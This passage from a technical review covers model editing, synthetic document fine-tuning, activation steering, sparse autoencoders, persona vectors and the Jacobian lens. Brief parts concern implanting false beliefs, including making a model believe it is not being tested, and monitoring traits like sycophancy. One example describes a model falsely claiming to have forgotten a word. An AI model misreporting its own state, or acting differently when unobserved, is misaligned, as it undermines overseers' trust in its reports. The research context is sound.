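When a prompt names the tower, the edited model uses the new location even if the prompt is very different from the sentence used for the edit. Meng and colleagues report that the model gave directions from Berlin as if the tower were in Rome, and suggested sights in Rome when asked what was nearby. In Thibodeau's tests, the model was asked how to get to the tower and gave a route past the Colosseum.

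The edit mostly has no effect until the name "Eiffel Tower" appears in the text. Thibodeau gave the edited model the prompt "The famous tower in Rome is called the", and it continued with "Colosseum". The same prompt about Paris still produced "Eiffel Tower", and once the model then added that the tower was in Rome. The formula explains both answers. "The famous tower in Rome" doesn't produce the Eiffel Tower's key, so the altered part of the matrix has little effect. In the Paris example, the model wrote the name from its old knowledge, and the name then triggered the edit.

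An edit can also miss descriptions of its subject, for the same reason. After Thibodeau changed Jeff Bezos's mother tongue to French, the model answered Spanish when asked about "the founder of Amazon". Thibodeau also edited where cheese comes from, which changed the answer for only some varieties of cheese and not for "fromage". The Bezos edit also led the model to invent details, giving him a childhood in Paris in one continuation and a birth in Quebec in another. Meng and colleagues caution that an edited model generates plausible new facts with no basis in evidence, so when an edit is used as a "what if" query, a consequence in the output could be deduced or invented.

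*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* counts failures like the Colosseum answer as evidence against a single pooled world-model. But the edit changes only one route to the fact. If the network reaches the same knowledge from both "Eiffel Tower" and "famous tower in Paris", the contradiction shows that the edit was incomplete, not that the unedited network had inconsistent beliefs.

### Ripple effects

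*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) turned such observations into a benchmark called RippleEdits. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates the benchmark's questions with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. After the edit, the model should give the new sibling's profession when asked for the profession of Prince's sibling. It should also name the new sibling when asked for the sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson" or of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. Its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same. Cohen and colleagues found that prominent editing methods often failed to carry edits through consistently, although the benchmark's questions went no further than two steps.

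One reason is the order in which a network combines facts. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and asked it questions such as "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" The network has to identify the building, then look up its country. The answer should be France after an edit that makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, and Spain after one that moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain.

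| Layers edited | Correct when the first fact is edited | Correct when the second fact is edited | Neighbouring facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

An edit to the second fact at layer 5 comes too early, because the network hasn't yet identified which building the question is about. He et al. therefore copied the edit into several layers, which raised the average of the two scores from 16.1% to 31.6%. All of the gain came from edits to the second fact, and the score for the first fact fell. The method also did severe damage, changing most neighbouring facts and making the text repetitive.

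These scores may understate what an edited model can conclude, because He and colleagues made it answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning. If it first wrote "the tallest building is the Eiffel Tower", the name would appear in the text and could trigger the ordinary lookup.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues took their editing results as confirmation of causal tracing, because edits worked best where tracing had found the strongest effects, at the subject's last token in the middle layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested whether this match holds for individual facts. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, editing that fact should succeed more often at the layers where its tracing effect is large.

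Causal tracing barely helps predict whether an edit at a given layer will succeed. Hase and colleagues predicted the success of each edit from the choice of layer alone, then added the tracing result for that fact. Across several editing methods and versions of the task, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in success. The result changed little when they edited five layers at once, to match the number restored in tracing.

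The two findings are compatible. Middle layers can be a good place to edit on average, even if the trace for the Eiffel Tower fact is almost no help in choosing where to edit that fact. But Hase and colleagues' result removes much of the support for the claim that ROME edits a fact where the model stores it. A successful edit shows that changing the edited layer can override the answer, and changing other layers may override it too.

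### Training on documents about a false world

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) implants a false claim without locating the fact in the model. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the claim is true, and the target model trains on them as ordinary text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared SDF with prompting and with AlphaEdit, a more recent method of direct weight editing. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Each SDF run mixed 40,000 tagged synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, because without the tag and the web pages the model brought up the claim in unrelated conversations.

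One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether it affected related answers, Slocum and colleagues had the model write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. SDF and prompting both did well on such tasks, but AlphaEdit did poorly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, because the researchers had to break each detailed story into single-sentence edits.

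Slocum and colleagues challenged the claim by telling the models to reason from first principles, or by having Claude argue against it over four turns of debate. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the SDF models usually defended it. In a second model, Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, had no consistent effect on SDF beliefs. Claims that contradict basic science held up less well. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

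Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on ordinary true and false statements. These probes classified most implanted claims as true after both SDF and prompting, even though the prompted models often abandoned the claims in debate. A "true" reading therefore doesn't show that a belief will last. For a stricter test, in a smaller Llama model, the researchers included implanted claims in the probe's training data. This probe identified most false claims it had not seen, missing only the most plausible ones, which concerned events just before or after the end of the model's original training data. The researchers caution that the difference it detected could come from the style of the synthetic documents and not from disbelief. One component of the probe responded to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may partly represent an implanted claim as a supposition.

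SDF has a less obvious weakness for "what if" queries. Its documents are written from a description that includes background and likely implications, partly to settle questions the bare claim leaves open, such as whether an inverse cube law would change the length of the year. This makes the counterfactual more definite, but any consequence stated in the documents is no longer the target model's own conclusion. A researcher who wants to know what the model would infer has to ask about consequences the documents leave out.

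SDF and prompting perform comparably on related tasks. To find out how a bakery would differ with hotter ovens, researchers can just ask the model to suppose the ovens are hotter, which takes much less work than training. Training is worth the extra work when the model might behave differently because it knows the premise is only a supposition. In a safety test, for example, researchers may want the model to believe that nobody is testing it.

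### One trained model for many questions

Each new claim normally needs its own training run. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a single training run work for new claims too. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in a tag before each document. They then put a new fact in the tag and used the model as an ordinary chatbot. They counted an answer as a success only if it relied on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source.

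On simple questions about new facts, the success rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The original model scored low largely because, when it went along with a fact, it almost always said where the fact came from. The trained model still gave in to pushback more readily than models given a separate SDF run for each fact. Further training to stop it citing the prompt helped on some tests, but Sutradhar and Roger note that this optimised the behaviour they were measuring, which makes the scores harder to trust.

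The method did less damage to models' ability to tell real entities from invented ones. Models trained on a single false fact became worse at this, while the model trained on many facts kept most of the ability. However, a first attempt to use the method in safety audits brought no benefit, because small models often already acted as if they believed ordinary prompts.

### Access, cost and undoing the edit

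All these methods require write access to the weights, which rules out models available only through a chat window. ROME needs one calculation per fact, and ordinary SDF needs a document collection and a training run per claim. Sutradhar and Roger's method replaces the repeated runs with a single large run.

Thibodeau reports that ROME could make only about ten edits before the model's performance degraded, although MEMIT, a successor that spreads edits over several layers, allows thousands. Some single ROME edits broke the model outright. *Rebuilding ROME*, by Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, traced these failures to irregularities in the implementation, and their corrected version made long series of edits without the same collapse.

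For separate "what if" questions, it is safest to start each time from a clean copy of the model. With ROME, that means restoring one matrix or subtracting the update. Slocum and colleagues trained small add-on matrices instead of changing the original weights, so removing them restores the model. If someone else made the edit and kept no copy of the original, the rank-one pattern can help identify which layer and relation they changed, as *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes.

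## Steering: Golden Gate Claude and persona vectors

Unlike a weight edit, steering lasts only for the current run, so a researcher can compare steered and unsteered replies and try different strengths. The chatbot dashboard used steering to change the model's estimates of its user, but the same operation works for any concept that has a direction.

The simplest way to find a direction needs two sets of examples, one with the concept and one without. The researcher runs both sets through the target model, saves the activation x at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

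v = mean(x with the concept) − mean(x without it)

While the model writes its reply, the researcher adds a multiple of v at that layer, usually at every token:

x′ = x + αv

The number α is the steering strength. At zero the model is unchanged, and a negative α pushes it away from the concept.

Suppose activations had only two numbers. Two texts about bridges give (2, 1) and (4, 3), averaging (3, 2). Two texts about other things give (1, 2) and (1, 0), averaging (1, 1). The steering vector is the difference between these averages, v = (2, 1). An unrelated sentence gives x = (0, 3). Its dot product with v is 3, compared with 5 and 11 for the bridge texts. Adding v once gives (2, 4) and a dot product of 8, the average for bridge texts. Adding it four times gives (8, 7) and a dot product of 23, more than twice as high as for either bridge text. The later layers then receive an activation unlike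 any the model produced by itself.

The subtraction also keeps unintended differences between the two sets. If both bridge texts came from travel guides and the other texts did not, v would point partly towards travel writing. Researchers therefore try to write pairs of examples that differ only in the concept.

Steering also requires choosing a layer and a strength. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025), a paper on social bias, used 300 examples for each of eight kinds of bias. It picked the layer where a linear boundary best separated the examples, and picked the strength by trying several on a separate set of questions.

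Researchers had long edited the output of image generators by adding vectors to their internal codes. Several papers applied this idea to language models in 2023. Activation addition, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, used the difference between a model's activations on a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Contrastive activation addition, by Nina Rimsky and colleagues, averaged the difference over many pairs. Andy Zou and colleagues proposed representation engineering, a broader programme of reading and controlling concepts through such vectors.

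### Finding directions without examples

All of these methods require someone to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead produces a long list of unlabeled directions, and people work out afterwards what each one stands for. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was Anthropic's medium-sized production model at the time.

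Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are based on the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than there are numbers in its activation vector. This is possible if the directions for different concepts are nearly at right angles and only a few concepts are active at a time. Each activation vector would then be a sum of a few directions from a very long list, which the SAE is trained to recover.

An SAE has two layers. The first computes a value for each entry in the list, called a feature:

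fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The second tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its value:

x̂ = b₀ + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) |dᵢ|

The first term measures the error in the copy. The second penalizes active features, which keeps most of them at zero. Without the length |dᵢ| in the penalty, training could lower the penalty without changing the copy, by making every fᵢ smaller and every dᵢ longer.

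The largest of the three SAEs had about 34 million features, about 65% of which were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active at a typical token, and the SAE's reconstruction captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so it missed up to 35%.

A feature initially has a number but no name. To label it, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly and describe what they have in common, or have a language model write the description. For the feature that Templeton and colleagues labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", nearly all the strongest activations were on references to the bridge. Weaker activations included some on other bridges and monuments.

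"Scaling Monosemanticity" checked the labels of four features by having Claude 3 Opus rate, from 0 to 3, how well each label fitted the text at about 1,000 of the feature's activations. The labels fitted well where the activations were strong. It was harder to test whether a feature activates every time its concept comes up, because nobody has an unbiased collection of texts about a concept. In one basic check, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active of all features on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

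Each label describes the text that activates a feature. It doesn't describe what happens when someone turns the feature up.

### Turning up the bridge

To steer with a feature, Templeton and colleagues divide the activation into the SAE's copy and the leftover error. They fix the feature's value in the copy at a chosen number c, and add the error back. Only one term in the sum changes, so the result is

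x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

This is the steering formula again, with dᵢ as the vector and a strength that varies from token to token. Templeton and colleagues call this clamping and apply it to every token, including those in the user's question. They measure c in multiples of the feature's highest value in the SAE's training data.

Clamping the bridge feature at ten times its maximum made the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic then put a steered version online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the steered model recommended spending $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and it wrote a love story about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When Willison (2024) asked it for pet pelican names, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", as he reports in a post also called *Golden Gate Claude*.

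The demo showed that the feature affects what the model writes. It revealed little about what the model represents about bridges, because the feature mostly changed the topic of its responses. Steering with two less famous features from the same paper comes closer to a "what if" query.

One feature is active when code adds numbers. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a function that multiplies its two inputs and asked for the result with inputs 1 and 2. The model normally answers 2. With the addition feature set to five times its maximum, it answered 3 and wrote that the function returns the sum.

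The other feature responds to errors in code. They showed the model a program with the variable "right" misspelt as "rihgt", which should produce an error message. When they clamped the feature to a large negative value, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the mistake. When they turned the feature up on correct code, the model predicted an error message. In both examples, the steered answer fits a specific different situation, such as a function that adds or a program without a bug.

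Templeton and colleagues also compared features with difference vectors made from one or two examples of each kind. They chose seven concepts for which feature steering had worked, which favored features in the comparison. The difference vector did about as well for two concepts and failed for the other five, though the researchers note that more examples might close the gap.

The demo is also hard to copy. *Eiffel Tower Llama* describes an attempt to reproduce it in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the Eiffel Tower in place of the bridge, and calls this "not as easy as one might think".

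### The bias study

Anthropic called the Golden Gate change precise and surgical. Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested that description quantitatively, using 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics. The researchers steered each feature at strengths from −20 to 20, then gave the model multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, social bias and political opinion.

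Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on general knowledge. Beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model could become unusable. The range was about the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers.

Within this range, many features had the expected effect. Turning up a feature labelled "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Turning up "multiple perspectives and balance" from 0 to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, without reducing accuracy on the bias test.

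Other effects were harder to predict. Raising the strength of the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10%, although readers might have expected a decrease from the label. Age bias rose by 13%, even though the feature isn't especially active in texts about age. The anti-abortion feature changed answers about immigration by 21.6%, far more than the 3.9% change from a feature about immigration.

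The researchers concluded that the texts that activate a feature cannot be used to reliably predict its effects. For example, the "gender bias awareness" feature is active in discussions of gender bias, including both texts that criticise the bias and texts that express it. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which appeared at about the same time, reports similar practical limits to steering.

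The study was limited to 29 features out of millions, and the researchers sampled only ten answers per question, so small differences could be noise. In a preliminary comparison, ordinary prompts changed the political answers about as much as steering the features did, with side effects of similar size.

### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

In 2025, doubts about steering extended to SAEs in general. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on SAE features were worse than ordinary linear probes at recognising harmful requests, and made SAE research a lower priority. On the steering benchmark AxBench, even simple baselines outperformed SAEs.

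A deeper objection is that some concepts may not be straight directions. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, cites evidence that not every SAE feature is interpretable or useful, and that models can represent concepts as curved surfaces. If a model arranged the months of the year in a circle, adding too much of the "June" direction would push the activation off the circle, where it would no longer correspond to any month. Barez suggests that rotating the activation could work better in such cases than adding to it.

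SAEs' defenders replied, in part, that people had been using them for the wrong job. If the concept is known and examples are easy to collect, a difference vector or a trained probe is the natural choice. An SAE helps when nobody knows what to look for.

Templeton and colleagues had already described such a case. They told Claude to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, though it cannot forget on request. They noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply, and they say they might not have thought to look for it. When they clamped the feature to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and said it could not really forget.

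The other reply, from Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov, concerned the choice of features. They found that the features that best describe the input are often not the ones that best control the output, and that SAE steering improved considerably when they selected features by their effect on the output. This agrees with Anthropic's bias study, and it means that researchers need to check both which texts activate a feature and what changes the feature causes.

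Neither reply solves the problem of missing features. Templeton and colleagues think they may have found only a small fraction of the features in the one layer they studied, and that the full set could be orders of magnitude larger. If a search for "deception" finds nothing, the model may still represent deception.

### From a written description to a direction

The method for finding persona vectors returns to subtracting averages, but automates collecting examples. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), researchers working with Anthropic give a language model a trait's name and a short description, and the model writes the prompts and questions needed to find the trait's direction. They studied traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up.

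Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, rebuilt this pipeline for a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For empathy, it works as follows.

1. Claude Haiku 3.5 writes five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the conversation. One prompt in each pair asks for compassion and the other for detachment.
2. It also writes 40 questions that give the trait a chance to show, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job.
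3. Llama answers every question under every system prompt, which makes 400 replies, and the researchers save its activations.
4. GPT-4.1-mini rates the empathy in each reply from 0 to 100. The researchers keep replies to the compassionate prompts that score above 50 and replies to the detached prompts that score below 50.
5. They average the activations over the tokens of each remaining reply, then over all the replies of each kind, and subtract the detached average from the compassionate one.

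The fourth step removes replies in which the model did not follow its instructions. Without it, the average for "compassionate" would include some cold replies. The process needs no hand-written examples and, unlike the age probes, no trained classifier.

The resulting vector can be used for a read query. Karny and colleagues measure how far the activation at the last token of a system prompt points along the vector, which gives a persona score before the chatbot writes anything. *Persona Vectors* had found that such readings correlate well with the trait in the reply that follows, but mainly because they distinguish one kind of system prompt from another. The readings were less reliable for subtler differences between replies.

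The vectors can also show how training has changed a model. *Persona Vectors* compared activations before and after fine-tuning and found that movement along a trait's vector accompanied a change in behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists this among the main results of *Persona Vectors*, along with monitoring, steering and preventative steering. In the last of these, researchers add the vector for an unwanted trait during training, so the training data pushes the weights less in that direction, and stop adding it afterwards.

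Karny and colleagues turned the scores into a chart for people who design their own chatbots. In an online study, participants' expectations differed from the scores for 11 of 15 traits. This doesn't prove that participants were wrong about how the chatbot would behave, because the study used the model's activations as the right answers. The chart increased participants' trust in the chatbot but didn't change how they revised its instructions. The rise in trust is a mixed result because there was no evidence that participants had designed better chatbots.

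For set queries, evidence suggests that persona vectors shift behaviour, though not evenly. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steered models playing strategic games towards and away from traits such as altruism. Steering towards a trait and steering away from it had consistently different effects, which suggests that altruism and its opposite may not lie on a single line. If so, subtracting the altruism vector produces a model with less of whatever the vector contains, rather than a selfish player. The paper also reports that the models' rhetoric could diverge from their strategy, so a test that scores only what a steered model writes about itself could miss how it acts.

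*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extends the method to 53 traits. It raises the steering strength in steps from 0 to 2.5 and classifies how each trait responds. Testing only one strength would not be enough, since a trait with no visible effect at 0.5 might respond strongly at 2. The paper then steers pairs of traits together.

*The Assistant Axis* extracts directions for 275 characters instead of separate traits. These directions differ mostly along a few dimensions, one of which measures how close the model is to its usual helpful-assistant character. Trained chat models are only loosely held to that character, so strongly steering a model toward a trait may also move it away from the assistant character. This makes strongly steered answers harder to interpret. In an earlier example, Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for AI assistants in Claude 3 Sonnet to minus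 two times its maximum, and the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a person.

### What a steered answer is evidence of

Steering suits questions about how a model would act if a trait, topic or mood were more present, because these come in degrees. For example, someone auditing a chatbot could turn up sycophancy and see which kinds of advice change first.

Steering is much less suited to individual facts. Turning up "Eiffel Tower" and "Rome" makes both topics prominent, but the sum of the two directions doesn't encode that the tower is in Rome. A model needs something like the binding vectors from the nurse and physicist example to connect them. ROME handles this case better because it changes the answer to one question about one subject.

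Turning a concept up also doesn't show how much it matters in ordinary use. The bridge feature is inactive in most conversations. Clamping it shows that it is enough to change a reply about pelicans, but such a reply normally doesn't involve the feature. To find out whether the model relies on a concept, researchers have to turn it down where it is already active, as Templeton and colleagues did with the bug in the code.

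The steering strength needs tuning because a push that is too weak has no visible effect, while one that is too strong makes the output incoherent. Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features outside the range they had observed, typically to between −10 and 10 times the observed maximum, and the right value differed between features. At about 100 times the maximum, the model typically repeated a single token forever. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, which compared a commercial feature-steering tool with prompting, also found that steering made text less coherent. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) therefore chooses a steering strength that keeps the text coherent, and measures the trait relative to the unsteered model.

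A common way to score the trade-off comes from AxBench. A judge model rates each reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), its relevance to the user's request (I) and its fluency (F), and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent reply full of bridges but only loosely related to the question (C = 2, I = 1, F = 2) scores 1.5, and one that ignores the question scores 0. Increasing the steering strength usually raises C and lowers the other two, so the best setting is an intermediate strength.

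A fluent answer may not describe a consistent alternative. Templeton and colleagues suspect that they needed such extreme values because they changed one feature at a time. In ordinary text, a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge also activates features for San Francisco, fog or tourism, depending on the sentence. Clamping one feature and leaving the rest alone creates a combination that might never occur naturally. Anthropic's bias study similarly describes steered states as possibly "ungrammatical" for the model.

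The Hawaii example from the dashboard shows how this affects an answer. A person's income doesn't affect airline schedules, so the claim that no direct flights existed can't be a correct account of a world in which the user is poor. It may instead be useful evidence about the model, that its ideas about poverty and about cheap, indirect travel are entangled.

Steering every token, as in the bias study, affects how the model processes the question as well as how it generates the reply. The answer may then change because the model interpreted the question differently. The researchers suggest steering only the reply's tokens to separate these two effects.

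One safeguard is to compare the vector's effect with that of a meaningless one. *Does Steering Break Your Model* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made such a vector by shuffling together the examples with and without the concept before taking the averages. If the real and shuffled vectors change an answer equally, the change probably comes from disturbing the model rather than from the concept. Another safeguard is to test the vector at several strengths. An effect that grows steadily from small strengths is more convincing than one that appears only when the text starts to become incoherent.

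### Steering methods in 2026

Much recent work tries to make steered activations more like natural ones. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that prompting a model to behave in a certain way changes its activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. A fixed vector shifts the activations at every token by the same amount, including tokens where the prompt would have had little effect.

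Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), replaces the fixed strength with one that a small learned function calculates from each activation:

x′ = x + α(x)v

This steering method is trained to reproduce the activation changes that a successful prompt makes. In the paper's tests, it beat earlier steering methods, especially among replies that stayed coherent, and compared favourably with prompting on two of three benchmarks. The design is attractive for a set query because it imitates activations that the model really produced.

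Yang and colleagues include PSR in SteerScope, a comparison of 23 methods on two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Several of the newer methods no longer add a fixed multiple of one vector:

| Method | How it changes the activation |
|---|---|
| PSR | adds a learned direction, with a strength that depends on the token |
| Spherical Steering | rotates the activation towards the concept and keeps its length the same |
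| AUSteer | changes only the components that best distinguish the concept, each by its own amount |
| ODESteer | takes several small steps and recalculates the direction at each one |
| FLAS | moves the activation along a path set by a second network, which receives a written description of the concept |

FLAS and a related method, HyperSteer, each train one shared network that produces the intervention for a new concept from its description. This makes them nearly as convenient as persona vectors, and they don't need a new set of replies for each concept.

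SteerScope uses up to 500 concepts and 15 measures, which cover concept strength, knowledge, mathematics, fluency and safety. No activation steering method on either model expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects overall. On the larger model, for example, the version of PSR that acts on all layers raised the concept score by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but lost an average of 0.12 on the normalised side-effect measures. Methods that learn their intervention generally did better than those that only take averages or pick an SAE feature.

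SteerScope counts many kinds of damage that the earlier benchmarks left out, so its result doesn't directly contradict Heyman and Vandeputte's. The best method therefore depends on which kinds of damage the user will accept. Steering can still reach strengths that a prompt cannot and, unlike a prompt, it lets a researcher adjust the strength continuously, for example by raising α from 1.0 to 1.5.

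SteerScope also tested vectors made from English examples on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The concept often came through as strongly as before, but the replies became less fluent and less relevant to the request. A steering strength tuned on one kind of text may therefore be too high for another, even if the concept appears as expected.

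## The Jacobian lens: swapping one concept for another

Steering strengthens or weakens a concept, but many "what if" questions require replacing one concept with another. For example, while a model is working out how many legs an animal has, a researcher might want to know what it would answer if it took the animal to be an ant instead of a spider. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) describes a way to do this inside the network. The paper's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives every token in the target model's vocabulary its own direction at every layer. Researchers therefore don't need to collect examples of a concept, as they do for persona vectors, or work out afterwards what a direction represents, as they do with a sparse autoencoder.

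### The logit lens

The J-lens refines an older technique, the logit lens, which Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, credit to the writer nostalgebraist. To choose the next token, a language model rescales the activation from its last layer and multiplies it by a fixed matrix W_U, the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so a token's score is the dot product of its row with the activation. The logit lens does the same with an activation h from an earlier layer:

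softmax(W_U norm(h))

The result is a ranked list of tokens, roughly what the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing.

The logit lens works fairly well near the end of the network, where activations already resemble those of the final layer, but the resemblance fades in earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a question that the model answers "red" after working out that the subject is Mars. The lens showed both "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but in the first 58% of the network it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

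Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) called the logit lens "often brittle" in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They trained a correction for each layer to make the readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The tuned lens predicts the output better, but this makes it less useful for seeing the model's intermediate steps. On the Mars question, it gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. Its training rewards only matching the final answer, so it doesn't encourage the lens to show the planet.

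### Measuring what an activation leads to

Gurnee and colleagues instead measure how the later layers transform an activation. Suppose the activation at layer ℓ and position t changes by a small amount. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation at position t and at every later position t′. For small changes the relationship is nearly linear:

Δh_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) Δh_ℓ,t

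The derivatives in the brackets form a Jacobian matrix. The entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th number of the final activation per unit change in the j-th number of the earlier activation.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two things: what an activation generally disposes the model to say, and what the model is doing with it in that particular text. In a question about legs, for instance, a representation of a spider might push the output towards "eight", while in a story about a cellar it would not. Averaging over many texts keeps the general disposition and washes out most of the rest:

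J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The average covers 1,000 passages of 128 tokens and, within each passage, every position t and every position t′ from t onwards. The calculation happens once per model and yields one square matrix per layer. The readout is then

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The Jacobian lens becomes the logit lens when J_ℓ is the identity matrix. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the direction v for one token, and the dot product h·v is that token's score, apart from the rescaling.

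The J-lens is based on how activations affect the output, whereas a probe is based on what they correlate with. But the lens describes the average effect of small changes, and a swap makes a large change in one text, so it was still unclear whether swaps would work.

A read query only requires looking at the top of the ranked list. In one test, a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and added that the pain was gone. Well before the user's request, the lens ranked "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" highly. With a normal dose of 1,000 mg, it showed "safe" and "safely". When applied to the same network before chat training, the lens showed only words like "pain" and "feels" for both doses.

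The list can also show the steps of a calculation. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the last token, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 about eight percent of the network's depth later, and 49 only in the final layers. This is the closest the method gets to a roll-forward query, although it shows steps in one calculation, not successive states of a scene.

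To compare the lenses more systematically, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts that require the model to compute a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found the hidden concept more reliably than the other two lenses on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets, including two-step factual questions, and the researchers still consider the logit lens very useful in practice.

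### From spider to ant

The swap takes an activation h and two token directions from the same layer, v_s for the source word "spider" and v_t for the target word "ant".

1. Put the two directions side by side as the columns of a matrix, V = [v_s v_t].
2. Find the two numbers c_s and c_t that bring c_s v_s + c_t v_t as close as possible to h. In matrix form this is c = V†h, where V† is the pseudoinverse of V.
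3. Exchange the two numbers. Call the reversed pair σ(c).
4. Add the difference to the activation: h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c).

The part of h that the two directions cannot express stays exactly as it was. Multiplying out the last formula gives

h′ = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

so the swap is a form of steering from "spider" towards "ant" that sets its own strength. It pushes hard if "spider" is much more strongly present than "ant", and does nothing if the two are equally present.

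Suppose activations had three numbers, with v_s = (2, 1, 0) for "spider" and v_t = (2, −1, 0) for "ant". The activation h = (10, 3, 7) contains four parts "spider" and one part "ant", since 4v_s + v_t = (10, 3, 0). The swap changes this to one part "spider" and four parts "ant", which gives h′ = (10, −3, 7). The first number stays at 10 because it is the same in both directions; it might represent being a small creature. The third stays at 7 because it is zero in both directions.

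Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the J-lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token, the most likely answer changed from 8 to 6. They had inserted only the animal, and the model still answered the question about legs using its own knowledge of ants, as it should for a "what if" query.

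A swap can also change a plan. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had affected the word before it. In a third example, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, and the lens showed "big" in English. Swapping "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

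### How often the swap works

For a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues used 50 factual questions that each required an unstated intermediate step, and chose each replacement at random from the same category as the original concept. A swap counted as a success only if the answer that fit the replacement became the most likely one. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Directions from the logit lens and the tuned lens changed the answer less often on all three.

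These swaps might have succeeded only because the direction for "spider" overlaps with the direction for "8", and "ant" with "6", so that swapping the animals also swapped the answers directly. To check, the researchers swapped either the intermediate concepts or the answers at different depths. If the overlap explained the successes, both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth. But the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%, which suggests that the model looked up the number of legs after the swap had changed the animal.

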